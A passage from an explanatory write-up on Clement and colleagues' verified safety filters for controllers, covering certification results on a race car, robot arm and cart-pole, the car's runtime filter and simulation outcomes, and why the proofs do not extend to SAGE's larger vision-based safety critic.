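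Clement and colleagues tested both methods on five systems with a limit of 150 minutes. For a model race car with four state variables, the earlier method produced no certificate in time, while the new one took 29 minutes on average. For a robot arm with six variables, the new method certified 70% of the states from which the backup controller stays safe, compared with 49% for the earlier one. For a cart balancing a pole, the new method's certified set was slightly smaller (45.0% against 45.9%), although the abstract reports larger sets on all systems. This difference is well within the variation between runs. Clement and colleagues explain that boxes fit the curved boundary of the cart problem badly.

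The race car's certificate takes as input the car's sideways position and heading relative to a planned path, and the free space on each side. It certifies 62% of the states from which the backup controller stays safe. At runtime, the filter predicts the next state under the proposed steering command and switches to the backup controller if that state's value is negative. In the simulation, steering responded 0.11 seconds late, so the filter first predicted where the car would be when the command took effect. This corrects for the delays discussed above if the prediction is accurate.

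Over five simulated runs with obstacles, the car had no collisions when it used the filter and five when it didn't. The filter intervened 58% of the time. With zero failures in five runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Clement and colleagues also drove a real one-tenth-scale car around six obstacles on a track that wasn't used in training.

The backup controller on its own hit an obstacle in four of the five simulated runs, although there is a proof that it keeps a simplified model of the car safe. That model leaves out the tyres, as did the one that made SafeSAC spin, and it assumes that the free room on either side never changes, whereas an obstacle narrows it suddenly. The proof also assumes that a network trained to imitate the car's motion does so exactly within the certified set. When the car leaves the set, the filter brakes, but there is no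 proof that braking keeps the car safe.

The same procedure couldn't verify SAGE's current safety critic. The critic has 224 hidden units instead of 64, not counting the encoder, which makes the search much harder. More fundamentally, the condition on $V(x')$ needs an equation for the next state, and SAGE's next state includes a compressed version of an image the camera hasn't taken yet. A world model could predict that image, but the proof would then apply to the real road only as far as the predictions matched it.
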